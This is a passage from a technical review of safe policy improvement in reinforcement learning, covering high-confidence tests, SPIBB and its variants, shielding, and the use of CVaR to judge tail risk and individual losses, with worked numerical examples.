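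The two policies can also overlap too little for the log to help. Suppose an action can come up once per run, and the baseline takes it with probability 0.001 and the new policy with probability 0.05. A log of 1,000 baseline runs has a 37% chance of not containing the action. If the action appears once, that run has a weight of 50 and represents 5% of the new policy's runs, which is the size of the entire tail at α = 0.05.

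Fitted models have the same problem, but it is harder to see because a neural network will produce a return distribution for an untried action by extrapolating from others. Sometimes the extrapolation is justified. Wu and colleagues show that for a system with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, the data must span the relevant combinations of situation and action but need not include every one. In other cases, the estimate depends on an assumption that cannot be tested with the logged data.

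More data from the same baseline won't cover the missing actions, so the evaluator needs samples of them from a simulator or a supervised trial. The sampling method of Bourigault and colleagues takes these samples where they would most improve the CVaR estimate. In their illustration, a policy visits two situations equally often, and the rewards in both have the same mean and variance, but only one can lead to a return below the CVaR cutoff. The method allocates 90% of the new samples to that situation, whereas sampling in proportion to visits would split them evenly.

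## When does a new policy count as a safe improvement over a baseline?

Once a developer has estimates for both policies, somebody must decide whether the new one may replace the baseline. Researchers on safe policy improvement usually decide by the expected return and not by the tail. Let ρ(π) be the expected return of the new policy π, and ρ(π_b) that of the baseline. The new policy counts as a safe improvement if

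P( ρ(π) ≥ ρ(π_b) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ

The margin ζ is the permitted loss against the baseline, and the error probability δ is the permitted chance of losing more than that.

The expected returns of the new policy and the baseline are fixed numbers, so the probability comes from the developer's limited data. In one reading, the probability is over the datasets the developer might have collected, and a training method may return a bad policy for at most a fraction δ of them. Laroche and colleagues define it over possible environments instead. They require that, given the data, the posterior probability that the new policy falls short of the baseline by more than ζ is at most δ. They take this form from Delage and Mannor's percentile criterion, which requires a policy's expected return to reach a minimum in most plausible environments.

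In both readings, the criterion guards against misjudging the expected return because of misleading data, but not against bad outcomes in single runs. The three-outcome policy from the first section has a slightly higher mean than its baseline but a far lower CVaR. A developer who knew every probability exactly could still call that policy a safe improvement, with ζ = 0 and no chance of error.

### High-confidence policy improvement

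*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) meets the criterion with a test before deployment. The user chooses δ and a minimum acceptable expected return. The algorithm uses one-fifth of the logged runs to find a single candidate policy and the other four-fifths to compute a lower confidence bound on its expected return, using importance weights. If the bound reaches the minimum, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found" and the baseline stays in place.

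To choose a candidate, the algorithm uses the training runs to predict each policy's lower bound on the test runs, then picks the most promising policy among those predicted to pass. With few runs, it tends to pick a policy that does very well in training and then fails the test. Thomas and colleagues therefore also search among mixtures of the baseline and a new policy. If the new policy has a weight of 0.5 and the baseline takes an action 40% of the time, the mixture takes that action between 20% and 70% of the time.

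They compare three ways of computing the bound. A concentration inequality relies on no false assumptions but is very conservative. A Student t-test assumes that the average is normally distributed, and a bootstrap can also exceed the permitted error rate, so they call methods that use either of these "semi-safe". In Mountain Car, a standard simulation of a car with a weak engine trying to leave a valley, the concentration inequality produced an improvement from 900 runs, or from 400 when the search used mixtures. The bootstrap needed as few as 50. At δ = 0.05, fewer than 0.6% of the policies declared safe in Mountain Car were wrongly accepted, and there were no errors in a small grid task or an advertising task built on real company data.

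A developer applying this recipe to CVaR should be careful with actions that the baseline never took. With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, as in the work of Thomas and colleagues, such actions make the estimated mean too low, which is the cautious direction, but they can make the weighted estimate of CVaR too high.

If the minimum acceptable return is an estimate of the baseline's performance, it will be too low when the data understate that performance. Thomas and colleagues set it this way in their experiments, and *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) likewise adopts a driving policy when the lower bound on its performance exceeds the current policy's estimated performance.

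*Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke, 2020) removes this fault with a rule that deploys a new policy only when its lower bound is at least as high as the deployed policy's upper bound. Either bound may fail, so the rule's error probability is 2δ. The rule is also strict. If both estimates have a standard error of 0.01, two one-sided 95% bounds require an observed gap of about 0.033. A 95% bound on the difference between the policies requires 0.023 if the errors are independent, and 0.010 if they have a correlation of 0.8, which can happen when both policies are evaluated on the same logged situations.

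### Baseline bootstrapping

Laroche and colleagues build the protection into training instead. Their method, safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), copies the baseline wherever the data are thin. ("Bootstrapping" here has nothing to do with resampling.)

They start from a result for problems with a finite number |X| of situations and |A| of actions. Let V_max be the largest possible size of a return, and γ the discount factor, by which a reward loses value with each step of delay. Suppose the log contains every combination of situation and action at least

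N∧ = [8 V_max² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²)] × ln( 2|X||A|2^|X| / δ )

times. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy that is best in a model fitted to the log has an expected return within ζ of the best possible, and so no more than ζ below the baseline.

No ordinary log meets this condition. For a grid of 25 squares with four actions, returns between −1 and 1, γ = 0.95, ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the threshold is about 8.2 million observations of every combination. SPIBB lets the developer choose N∧ and accepts that some combinations will fall short of it. For those, the new policy must use the baseline's probability:

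π(a|x) = π_b(a|x) if the log contains (x, a) fewer than N∧ times

The remaining probability goes to the well-sampled action with the highest estimated value. In the table, a delivery policy chooses among three routes after 100 logged deliveries, and N∧ is 20.

| Route | Times logged | Estimated return | Baseline probability | Best in the fitted model | SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 70 | 8 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
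| Ring road | 25 | 9 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Tunnel | 5 | 12 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |

The estimated expected return rises from 8.45 to 9.15. The tunnel contributes 0.05 × 12 to both figures, so an error in its estimate cancels out of the comparison. If the tunnel's true mean is 2, the SPIBB policy still beats the baseline by 0.70, whereas the policy that is best in the fitted model has an expected return of 2.

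The theorem for SPIBB gives the margin that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

ζ = [4 V_max / (1 − γ)] × √( (2/N∧) ln( 2|X||A|2^|X| / δ ) ) − (estimated improvement over the baseline)

A higher N∧ shrinks the first term but makes the new policy copy the baseline more often. If N∧ is above the highest count in the log, SPIBB returns the baseline.

In the grid example with N∧ = 50, the first term is about 81, although no policy can lose more than 2. Reducing it to 0.1 takes about 33 million observations. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, report a tighter bound that replaces the exponential 2^|X| with a power of the number of situations. With 1,000 situations and four actions, the logarithm falls from about 705 to about 22. They also propose pooling observations known to share the same probabilities, such as slips on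 different squares of an icy grid. In their tests, this reduced the data needed by several orders of magnitude.

A variant of SPIBB loses the guarantee because it may reduce the probability of a poorly sampled action, though it may not raise it. The original method also needs the baseline's action probabilities, and *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) covers the case where the developer has to estimate them.

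Counting how often each situation has occurred helps little when a policy works from camera images, because almost every situation is new. For such problems, Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) limit how far each update may change the policy while it learns by interacting with its environment. In their paper, *Deep SPI*, a constant C sets this limit. If C is 1.2, an update can raise or lower the probability of any action by at most a fifth of its current value. They prove that such updates never lower the expected return in finite problems if the learner knows the true values of the actions.

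Importance weighting is impractical for long runs because the data it needs grows exponentially with their length. SPIBB avoids this exponential growth. If V_max stays the same, its margin grows only in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), which Laroche and colleagues use to measure how far ahead the policy looks. Unlike SPIBB, importance weighting does not require a finite list of situations.

Neither method prevents a new policy from having a better average return but a worse tail than the baseline. Suppose the main road always returns 8 and the tunnel 12, while the ring road returns 10 on nine days out of ten and 0 on the tenth. The estimated means in the table are then exactly right. At α = 0.05, half of the baseline's worst 5% of runs return 0 and half return 8, so its CVaR is 4. The SPIBB policy returns 0 on 9.5% of runs, which fills the whole 5% tail, so its CVaR is 0.

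### Where CVaR can enter the decision

An evaluator who cares about single runs can require the new policy's episode-level CVaR to be no lower than the baseline's, and check this by comparing a lower bound on the new policy's CVaR with an upper bound on the baseline's. On its own, this test can approve a poor policy. For example, if the baseline is the three-outcome policy, replacing it with one that earns 0.35 on every run raises CVaR at α = 0.10 from 0.3 to 0.35 but lowers the mean by 0.57.

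A CVaR floor therefore works better as an addition to the mean than as a replacement for it. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (2023) credits Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2014) with learning algorithms that maximise expected return subject to a CVaR constraint. The corresponding approval rule accepts a policy only if it passes the standard criterion and a lower bound on its CVaR is above the floor. For a single candidate, the evaluator can run both tests at the full δ, because a policy that violates either condition is accepted only if it passes the test for that condition, which happens with probability at most δ.

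Setting a minimum CVaR also partly protects the mean return, because CVaR never exceeds the mean. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2022) uses this fact to show that a policy with a CVaR of at least β has an expected return of at least β. The protection is weak when β is far below the baseline's mean, as it usually is.

The constraint also changes how training responds to a breach. Many methods raise a penalty when a policy's estimated cost exceeds a limit and lower the penalty when the cost is below that limit. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) compares two triggers for the penalty, the average cost and the CVaR of the cost. The CVaR is the larger of the two, so using it makes the penalty rise faster after a breach and fall more slowly.

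CVaR can also replace the probability in the standard criterion. For each plausible environment M, let

D(M) = ρ(π, M) − ρ(π_b, M)

be the new policy's gain in expected return. The stricter criterion is

CVaR_δ(D) ≥ −ζ

where the worst fraction δ now consists of environments. To see that it implies the standard one, recall that CVaR_δ(D) is the average of the quantiles q(u) of D for u from 0 to δ. Quantiles never fall as u rises, so none of these exceeds q(δ), and neither does their average. Hence

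−ζ ≤ CVaR_δ(D) ≤ q(δ)

By the definition of a quantile, D falls below q(δ) with probability at most δ. It therefore falls below −ζ with probability at most δ, so P(D ≥ −ζ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The converse fails, because the standard criterion ignores the size of a loss once it exceeds ζ. Suppose the new policy gains 0.05 in 96% of plausible environments and loses 0.6 in the other 4%. With ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 it passes the standard criterion, and it would still pass if the loss were 600. The CVaR is

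(0.04 × (−0.6) + 0.01 × 0.05) / 0.05 = −0.47

so it fails the stricter one.

A lemma by Bongole and Zamani derives a lower bound on CVaR from the probability condition. If D is the gain over the baseline, no environment produces a loss greater than m, and losses above ζ have probability at most δ, then CVaR_α(D) is at least −ζ − mδ/α. At α = δ the bound is −ζ − m, which adds nothing to the assumed limit on losses. With m = 1, α = 0.05 and δ = 0.001, it is −ζ − 0.02. If the largest possible loss is known, a developer can therefore get close to the CVaR criterion by requiring δ to be much smaller than α.

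To check the stricter criterion for one policy at δ = 0.05, the evaluator can draw 2,000 environments from the posterior and average the 100 lowest values of D. Finding the best policy is much harder, since even the percentile criterion is NP-hard to optimise. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) approximates the percentile criterion by finding the policy with the best worst case over a set of plausible environments.

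*Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016) selects the policy whose smallest gain over the baseline, across all environments in the set, is as large as possible. The baseline always has a gain of zero, so the selected policy's smallest gain cannot be negative, and that policy is safe if the true environment is in the set. This problem is NP-hard too.

The stricter criterion still compares expected returns within each environment, so it would not detect the failures on the ring road. Applying the same calculation to each person's gain or loss would instead show whether some people end up worse off.

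### Choosing ζ, δ and α

The margin ζ is a loss that users or owners will bear, so they are better placed than the developer to set it, and they should set it before anyone sees the results. But Engelen and colleagues report that developers commonly set N∧ and δ by hand and then compute ζ. The resulting margin is informative only if somebody compares it with the loss that users or owners can accept.

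The tail level α and the error probability δ are both often set to 0.05, but for different reasons. Setting α to 0.05 reflects a judgment that the worst 5% of runs matter enough to be evaluated separately, however much data is available. The decision-maker who sets δ to 0.05 accepts up to a 5% chance of drawing the wrong conclusion from the evidence. More data allows a smaller δ without widening the margin.

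Tuning δ for performance can also make it meaningless as a safety limit. When Laroche and colleagues tuned high-confidence policy improvement for their benchmark, it performed best at δ = 0.9, which allows a bad policy up to nine times out of ten.

Repeated updates need a smaller δ. Thomas and colleagues originally wrote that the chance of accepting at least one bad policy over k rounds is at most 2δ. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects this to kδ, or 1 if that is smaller. With δ = 0.05, the bound reaches 1 at 20 rounds and guarantees nothing. Keeping the total at 5% over 20 rounds requires δ = 0.0025 per round. If each new policy becomes the next baseline, the margin ζ also adds up, so with ζ = 0.01, 20 approved updates can lower the expected return by 0.2. Comparing every candidate with the original baseline prevents this drift.

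### Selecting and testing on the same data

A developer who searches for the best candidate and then tests it on the same runs will approve too many bad policies. Thomas and colleagues note that testing just two policies on the same data can raise the error probability from δ to 2δ. With 20 unsafe candidates and independent tests at 5%, the chance that at least one passes can reach 64%. Jagerman and colleagues' algorithm trains its policy on the same log that it later uses for the bounds, and they do not correct for this reuse in their safety proof.

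Setting aside test data for a single candidate removes the problem but leaves fewer returns in the tail. With 800 of 1,000 runs in the test set, an estimate of CVaR at α = 0.05 averages the 40 lowest returns instead of the 50 lowest.

*Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (2018) tests several candidate policies together and controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of bad policies among those accepted. This suits a developer who plans to run many policies, but it allows more errors than limiting the chance of accepting even one bad policy.

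If bounds hold for all candidates at once, the same data can be used to select a policy and test it. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, use such bounds for language models that generate N answers and return the one a scoring model rates highest. A larger N always raises the score, but the true accuracy can peak and then fall. They choose the N with the highest lower bound on the improvement over a single answer, and keep N = 1 if no bound is positive.

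With enough data, the chance of choosing an N that lowers average accuracy is provably at most about δ. In tests on school mathematics problems with a strong model and a weak scorer, fixing N at 256 often lowered average accuracy. Choosing the N with the highest estimated accuracy did so less often, and the rule with the lower bound did so least often.

### Abstaining and keeping the baseline

High-confidence policy improvement accepts or rejects a policy as a whole, so weak evidence about a few situations can block a change that would clearly help in the rest. Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning with Abstention*, let the new policy defer to the baseline case by case. They study choices between two options, such as treating a patient or not:

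1. On half of the training data, the method finds the policy with the best estimated result, and keeps every other policy that comes close to it.
2. It makes each of these policies abstain wherever it disagrees with the best one.
3. On the other half, it picks the abstaining policy with the highest estimated value. Each abstention earns the average result of the two options plus a small bonus.
4. It replaces the abstentions with the baseline's choices and tests the resulting policy on separate data.

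A higher bonus makes the policy abstain more often, which keeps it closer to the baseline. The method tries several bonuses and returns the first policy whose lower bound on the improvement is positive. With five bonuses, each test uses δ/5, so the total error probability is at most δ if the normal approximation behind the bounds is accurate.

On synthetic data with δ = 0.05, the method wrongly accepted a worse policy in at most 5% of more than 2,000 repetitions. With 1,000 or more observations, it improved on the baseline more often, and by more, than two versions of high-confidence policy improvement. It also beat a simpler method that tests only the policy with the best estimated result. With 500 or fewer observations, the simpler method did better, so abstention doesn't solve the problem of very small datasets. The tests measured only average outcomes.

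A method that falls back on the baseline is only as safe as the baseline. Jagerman and colleagues assume that the baseline's actions carry no risk, which is reasonable for a search engine already in use. But if the baseline is a treatment rule that harms one patient in fifty, a result of "No Solution Found" keeps that rule in place, and the rate of harm stays the same until somebody collects better evidence.

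## What do experiments on safe policy improvement show when they report CVaR?

The guarantees behind safe policy improvement usually require far more data than researchers have. Researchers therefore also test their methods in simulators, where they can repeat the training many times, and several groups report the CVaR of the results alongside the mean. This is a training-level CVaR, so its tail contains the worst trained policies rather than the worst single runs of a policy.

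### The shared protocol

The practice of reporting CVaR comes from the SPIBB experiments of Laroche and colleagues. In each repetition, a fixed policy, normally the baseline, produces a dataset in a simulator that stands in for the true environment, and each method trains a new policy on that dataset. The researchers compute each new policy's expected return in the simulator, then average the lowest 1% or 10% of each method's returns across repetitions. Repeating this for datasets of different sizes gives a curve that they can compare with the baseline's return.

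If the 1% CVaR is at least the baseline's expected return, then at most 1% of datasets lead to a policy worse than the baseline, because CVaR never exceeds the quantile at the same level. The method then meets the standard criterion with ζ = 0 and δ = 0.01 for that environment and dataset size. A method can also meet this criterion when its CVaR is below the baseline's expected return, because a few very bad policies can pull the CVaR down even if fewer than 1% of datasets lead to a policy worse than the baseline.

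Three later papers follow the same protocol: *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019), a paper by Engelen and colleagues, and *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026). The number of repetitions varies greatly and limits which failures an experiment can detect. The last column of the table gives the chance that an experiment would contain no example of a training failure that occurs, on average, once in 1,000 repetitions.

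| Experiment | Repetitions | Tail level | Policies in the tail | Chance of missing the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laroche and colleagues and Nadjahi and colleagues, small environments | 100,000 | 1% | 1,000 | practically 0 |
| Engelen and colleagues | 1,024 | 1% | about 10 | 36% |
| Galesloot and colleagues | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 37% |
| Laroche and colleagues and Nadjahi and colleagues, helicopter task | 300 | 10% | 30 | 74% to 98% |

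The helicopter figure is a range because the 300 repetitions are 15 training runs on each of 20 datasets. The chance is 74% if the failure depends only on the random seed, and 98% if it depends only on the dataset.

### The grid experiment

Laroche and colleagues run their first test on a 5×5 grid. The agent starts in one corner and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the opposite corner. A move goes in the intended direction 75% of the time, backwards 5% of the time and to each side 10% of the time. A reward loses 5% of its value with each step of delay. The baseline has an expected return of 0.4, which corresponds to arriving after about 18 steps, and the best possible policy has 0.6, which corresponds to about 10.

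The simplest competing method fits a model to the dataset and picks the policy that is best in that model. On average it improved on the baseline, but it stayed well short of the optimum, and more data did not always help. Its 1% CVaR was poor, at times even with very large datasets. The baseline takes some actions so rarely that a large dataset may contain them only once or twice. If those few attempts all succeeded, the fitted model gives the action a 100% chance of success, and the new policy relies on that estimate.

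This may also be why more data sometimes made results worse. Laroche and colleagues gave actions that never appear in the dataset a very low value, so the method avoided them. Once an action appears, the method may choose it, but its value estimate is least reliable when it has appeared only once or twice.

A more cautious competing method, RaMDP, subtracts a penalty of κ/√N from the estimated reward of an action that the dataset contains N times. With κ = 0.003, it tied for the best mean performance with the relaxed variant of SPIBB, which may lower the probability of a poorly sampled action but not raise it. Despite this tie, on small datasets the worst 1% of RaMDP's policies did far worse than the baseline, while the SPIBB variant's 1% CVaR stayed above it.

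RaMDP also needed precise tuning. With κ at 0.002 or below, it behaved like the method with no penalty, and at 0.004 or above its policies avoided the area around the goal. Laroche and colleagues found 0.003 by trying many values in the simulator. A developer with one dataset and no access to the true environment can't do that, so would probably get worse results than the published curve. The same applies to every method in the comparison that was tuned this way, including SPIBB, although SPIBB worked over a wider range of settings.

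A method can also fail by being too cautious. The robust method in the comparison picks the policy with the best worst case over all plausible environments. The policy it learned stayed in the middle of the grid, where there was the most data and the model was most certain, instead of moving toward the goal. Its 1% CVaR was too low to appear on the graph.

In this test, the relaxed variant of SPIBB had a better 1% CVaR than the original version, even though only the original has a safety guarantee. But when a uniformly random policy, rather than the baseline, collected the data, the original did slightly better. Laroche and colleagues explain that the variant had benefited from the baseline's tendency to choose better-than-average actions. Random data also improved the simplest method, whose 1% CVaR reached the baseline's level with 100 recorded runs. The CVaR therefore depends on how evenly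 the dataset covers the actions as well as on the training method.

### Random environments and the strength of the baseline

A single grid could favour one method by chance, so Laroche and colleagues also generated random environments, each with 50 situations and four actions. Each repetition uses a new environment, baseline and dataset, so the worst 1% of repetitions can reflect difficult environments as well as unlucky datasets.

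To compare results across environments, the researchers rescale each policy's expected return ρ(π) using the returns of the baseline π_b and the best possible policy π*:

score = [ρ(π) − ρ(π_b)] / [ρ(π*) − ρ(π_b)]

The baseline scores 0 and the best policy scores 1. The researchers also set the baseline's strength with a number η, which places the baseline's return between that of a uniformly random policy (η = 0) and that of the best policy (η = 1).

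With a weak baseline (η = 0.1), the simplest method and RaMDP had the best mean performance and were also the safest, while SPIBB was too cautious on small datasets. With a strong baseline (η = 0.9), the simplest method, RaMDP and the two SPIBB versions had fairly similar means, but only the SPIBB versions did acceptably well on the 1% CVaR.

Part of this contrast comes from the scale. A policy no better than random choice scores −0.11 against the weak baseline and −9 against the strong one, because the denominator shrinks as the baseline approaches the optimum. Laroche and colleagues note that a score of −0.5 against the strong baseline is still good. A policy with that score closes 85% of the gap between random choice and the optimum, compared with 90% for the baseline.

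The scale is still reasonable for this purpose. A developer with a strong baseline has little to gain and much to lose from replacing it, and an average over datasets can hide the losses. But readers can't interpret a normalised CVaR as an amount of harm unless they also know how strong the baseline is.

### The helicopter task

Laroche and colleagues also tested a neural-network version of SPIBB on a simulated helicopter that has to land near one corner of a square. Landing 0.2 side lengths from the corner earns 1, and landing 0.1 side lengths away earns 6. Landing far away can earn as little as −1, as can flying too fast, which melts the motor. Because positions and speeds vary continuously, the method replaces exact counts by adding up how similar each recorded situation is to the current one.

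SPIBB improved significantly on the baseline's mean with a threshold N∧ of 1, but the 10% CVaR improved significantly only with a threshold of 8 or higher. A developer who tuned N∧ by the mean alone could have chosen a setting that raised the mean without significantly improving the worst tenth of policies.

The threshold is also crude, since an action seen just under N∧ times keeps its old probability exactly, while an action seen N∧ times may take any probability. Nadjahi and colleagues replace the threshold with a budget for changes in each situation x:

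Σ_a e(x,a) |π(a|x) − π_b(a|x)| ≤ ε

Here e(x,a) measures the model's uncertainty about action a, and in the helicopter task it is 1/√N. Changing the probability of a rarely seen action uses more of the budget ε.

In the delivery example, the dataset contains the main road 70 times and the tunnel five times, with estimated returns of 8 and 12. Under this rule, each unit of probability moved from the main road to the tunnel counts for 1/√70 + 1/√5, or about 0.57, against the limit ε. With ε = 0.1, the method can move about 0.18, raising the tunnel's share of deliveries from 5% to about 23%. SPIBB with a threshold of 20 would have left it at 5%. If the tunnel's estimate is right, the change raises the average return by about 0.7 per delivery. If the tunnel's true mean is 2, the change lowers it by about 1.1.

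The table gives results from Nadjahi and colleagues for the two smallest datasets, with each method at its best setting. Dataset size is the number of recorded steps. DQN is a standard neural-network method with no protection against sparse data.

| Method | Mean, 1,000 steps | 10% CVaR, 1,000 steps | Mean, 3,000 steps | 10% CVaR, 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.30 | 1.59 | 2.30 | 1.59 |
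| DQN | −0.91 | −1.00 | −0.72 | −1.00 |
| RaMDP | not reported | not reported | 0.85 | −0.70 |
| SPIBB | 2.74 | 1.91 | 3.19 | 2.37 |
| Soft-SPIBB | 2.72 | 1.88 | 3.23 | 2.38 |

DQN's CVaR of −1.00 is the lowest possible value, so the worst tenth of its policies earned the minimum on every test flight. With 10,000 steps, its mean rose to 0.22, but its CVaR stayed at −1.00. Soft-SPIBB and SPIBB are practically equal in both columns, so these results show no benefit from the softer rule at these sizes. Nadjahi and colleagues report a clearer advantage for Soft-SPIBB with 10,000 steps, and less sensitivity to the choice of setting.

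The baseline's training-level CVaR is below its mean because evaluation is inexact, as Laroche and colleagues explain for their own version of this graph. The baseline is the same policy in every repetition, so the two figures would be equal if evaluation were exact. But each score is the average of a limited number of test flights, and 1.59 is the average of the lowest tenth of those scores. If the evaluation errors are roughly normal, their standard deviation is about 0.4.

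The trained policies' scores also contain errors, which lower their CVaRs. Even so, with 3,000 steps, SPIBB's CVaR of 2.37 is above the baseline's mean, which is good evidence that the worst tenth of SPIBB's policies were at least as good as the baseline. With 1,000 steps, SPIBB's CVaR of 1.91 is above the baseline's noisy CVaR but not its mean, so its policies could all have been better than the baseline, or some could have been worse.

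The 300 repetitions also provide less information than 300 independent runs would. The worst 10% is 30 policies, and two bad datasets with 15 training runs each could account for all of them. The random seed also matters, at least for DQN. In a preliminary experiment, Laroche and colleagues trained DQN repeatedly on one dataset of 10,000 steps and got very different policies depending on the seed. SPIBB gave stable results on the same dataset once N∧ was at least 4.

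### Losses inside a very large margin

Engelen and colleagues used the protocol to test their method, which pools observations so that it needs less data. They repeated each experiment with 1,024 seeds and reported the mean, the 10% CVaR and the 1% CVaR.

The CVaR curves showed that in three of the five environments (a taxi task, a resource-gathering task and rock-paper-scissors), some seeds produced policies worse than the baseline, and these losses were more severe with pooling than without it. Pooling makes many situations share one estimate, so an unlucky sample distorts all of them. In rock-paper-scissors, raising N∧ from 200 to 1,000 reduced the losses, and pooling still needed less data.

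Engelen and colleagues point out that every observed loss was within the permitted margin ζ. At δ = 0.05, that margin was about 2,895 in the taxi task. In rock-paper-scissors it was about 41.4 with N∧ = 200 and 19.1 with N∧ = 1,000.

These margins are too wide to rule out much. The game has 20 rounds, each worth 1, 0 or −1, so a total score lies between −20 and 20, and discounting narrows the range further. No policy can score more than 40 points below any baseline, so a margin of 41.4 rules out nothing. The margin of 19.1 still allows a loss of nearly half the full range. The theorem is correct, but a developer who knew only that the method satisfied it would know almost nothing about how bad a new policy could be.

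Unlike the guarantee, the CVaR curve shows how large the losses were in the worst 1% or 10% of repetitions and how quickly they shrank as the data grew. It can also show a difference between two methods that satisfy the same theorem, as it did for the versions with and without pooling.

But unlike the theorem, which applies to any environment that meets its assumptions, the curve describes only the simulated environment that produced it. To draw it, researchers must generate a thousand datasets and know the true value of every policy. A developer who knew those values could pick the best policy directly. For a developer with a single dataset, a good CVaR in published tests is a reason to try a training method, but it is little help in judging whether that dataset is one that leads the method to a poor policy.

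In other experiments, too, a stronger safety proof did not improve the lower tail. Nadjahi and colleagues prove that Soft-SPIBB is safe when it updates the policy only once, but they need a further assumption to prove it for the full version. In their random environments, the single-update version was no safer than the full version and fell behind it as the datasets grew.

### Shielding

A policy can beat its baseline and still be dangerous. Galesloot and colleagues object that SPIBB only assumes its baseline to be safe, and that approximate improvement over such a policy puts no limit on how often the new one reaches a dangerous state. Their remedy is a shield, a rule that removes actions which are too likely to end in a situation from a list of unsafe ones. Somebody has to supply that list, a list of target situations, and a map of which situations can follow which. The method then computes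 the shield from the dataset:

1. For each possible transition, it puts an interval around the estimated probability. The half-width is √(ln(2/δ_T)/(2N)), where N is the number of times the dataset contains the action in that situation, and δ_T is the total permitted error probability divided by the number of possible transitions.
2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability, within those intervals, of reaching a target without passing through an unsafe situation, if the policy makes the safest choices afterwards.
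3. It removes the action if the corresponding probability of failure is above a threshold θ, which was 0.2 in three of the tests and 0.01 in the fourth.

SPIBB then chooses among the remaining actions. The shield also applies to the baseline, so SPIBB no longer falls back on actions the shield has removed.

Galesloot and colleagues ran every experiment 1,000 times, so their 1% CVaR is the average performance of the ten worst policies. They tested SPIBB and DUIPI, a method that penalises actions with uncertain values, each with and without a shield. In the largest test, a version of Pacman with two randomly moving ghosts and about 118,000 situations, the 1% CVaR of the shielded methods was higher than the mean of the unshielded ones at every dataset size.

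A difference that large is unlikely to come from chance variation among ten policies. However, the shielded methods used the list of unsafe situations and the map, while the unshielded ones did not. The experiment therefore shows how valuable that information is, and gives less evidence about how the methods would compare if all of them could use it. With plenty of data, the shielded and unshielded methods tended to reach similar results.

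In the Frozen Lake test, an agent crosses an 8×8 grid and must avoid holes in the ice. With small datasets, the shielded methods produced policies that stayed out of the holes but never reached the goal, and their returns were close to zero. The unshielded policies also failed to reach the goal, and some of their actions led into holes. The shield clearly improved the CVaR, but an agent that does nothing useful would get about the same score. With larger datasets, the shielded policies earned higher returns.

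The shield's formal guarantee does not keep a policy's total chance of failure below θ, because the method checks each action from the current situation onwards and ignores the risks already taken. Suppose θ is 0.2 and a policy takes five actions in a row, each with just under a 20% chance of immediate failure and a completely safe way to continue if it doesn't fail. Every action passes the test, but the policy has about a 67% chance of failing during the sequence.

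The guarantee also requires a lot of data. In Pacman, at least 472,000 possible transitions share a total error probability of 0.1. By the formula above, an action must be observed about 80,000 times in one situation before the half-width falls to 0.01, the value of θ in that test. When no action meets the threshold, the method permits the closest ones, and the theorem no longer applies. The measured results in Pacman are therefore probably better evidence for the shield than the theorem is.

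Galesloot and colleagues judge the safety of the resulting policies mainly by their expected returns. In all four tests, unsafe situations bring a negative reward and safe ones a reward of zero or more, so a policy with a negative expected return must sometimes end up somewhere unsafe. A policy with a positive expected return can also end up somewhere unsafe, because the expected return averages its failures with its successes. The training-level CVaR is calculated from these averages, so it has the same limitation.

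The baselines in these tests illustrate the original objection. In Wet Chicken, a boat earns more the closer it gets to a waterfall, as long as it doesn't go over. The baseline policy steers at random 95% of the time, so a new policy could improve on it in all 1,000 repetitions and still regularly go over the edge.

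## Does a better CVaR mean that nobody is made worse off?

A new policy can have a better CVaR than the baseline and still leave many people worse off, because the people who fare worst may not be the same under the two policies.

### Two groups that trade places

Suppose a service has two equal-sized groups of customers. The table gives each customer's outcome under the baseline and two possible replacements.

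| | Each customer in group A | Each customer in group B | Mean | CVaR at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Plain swap | 2 | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Swap with a bonus | 3 | 11 | 7 | 3 |

The plain swap has the same distribution of outcomes as the baseline, so its CVaR is also the same at every tail level. Yet everyone in group A, half of the population, loses 8. The swap with a bonus raises CVaR by 1 at every tail level, but everyone in group A still loses 7.

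Kallus (2022), in *Treatment Effect Risk*, points out that a new policy can make some individuals worse off even when anyone who prefers higher outcomes would choose its outcome distribution over the old one. Replacing CVaR with another measure of the two distributions therefore doesn't solve the problem.

### The paired difference

To detect such losses, an evaluator has to compare the two outcomes of the same person. Let X be a person's outcome under the new policy and Y the same person's outcome under the baseline. The paired difference is

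D = X − Y

and CVaR_α(D) is the average change among the α-fraction of people whom the switch affects worst. At α = 0.05 it is −8 for the plain swap and −7 for the swap with a bonus.

The CVaR of D can never exceed the improvement in CVaR. By the subadditivity axiom, which for returns makes the CVaR of a sum at least the sum of the CVaRs, and because X = Y + D,

CVaR_α(X) ≥ CVaR_α(Y) + CVaR_α(D)

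and hence

CVaR_α(D) ≤ CVaR_α(X) − CVaR_α(Y)

If CVaR_α(D) is zero or more, the new policy's CVaR is at least as good as the baseline's. The swaps show that the converse is false, so a non-negative CVaR_α(D) is the stronger finding. But some people can still be worse off. If 1% of people lose 1 and everyone else gains 0.5, CVaR_α(D) at α = 0.05 is (0.01 × (−1) + 0.04 × 0.5)/0.05 = 0.2.

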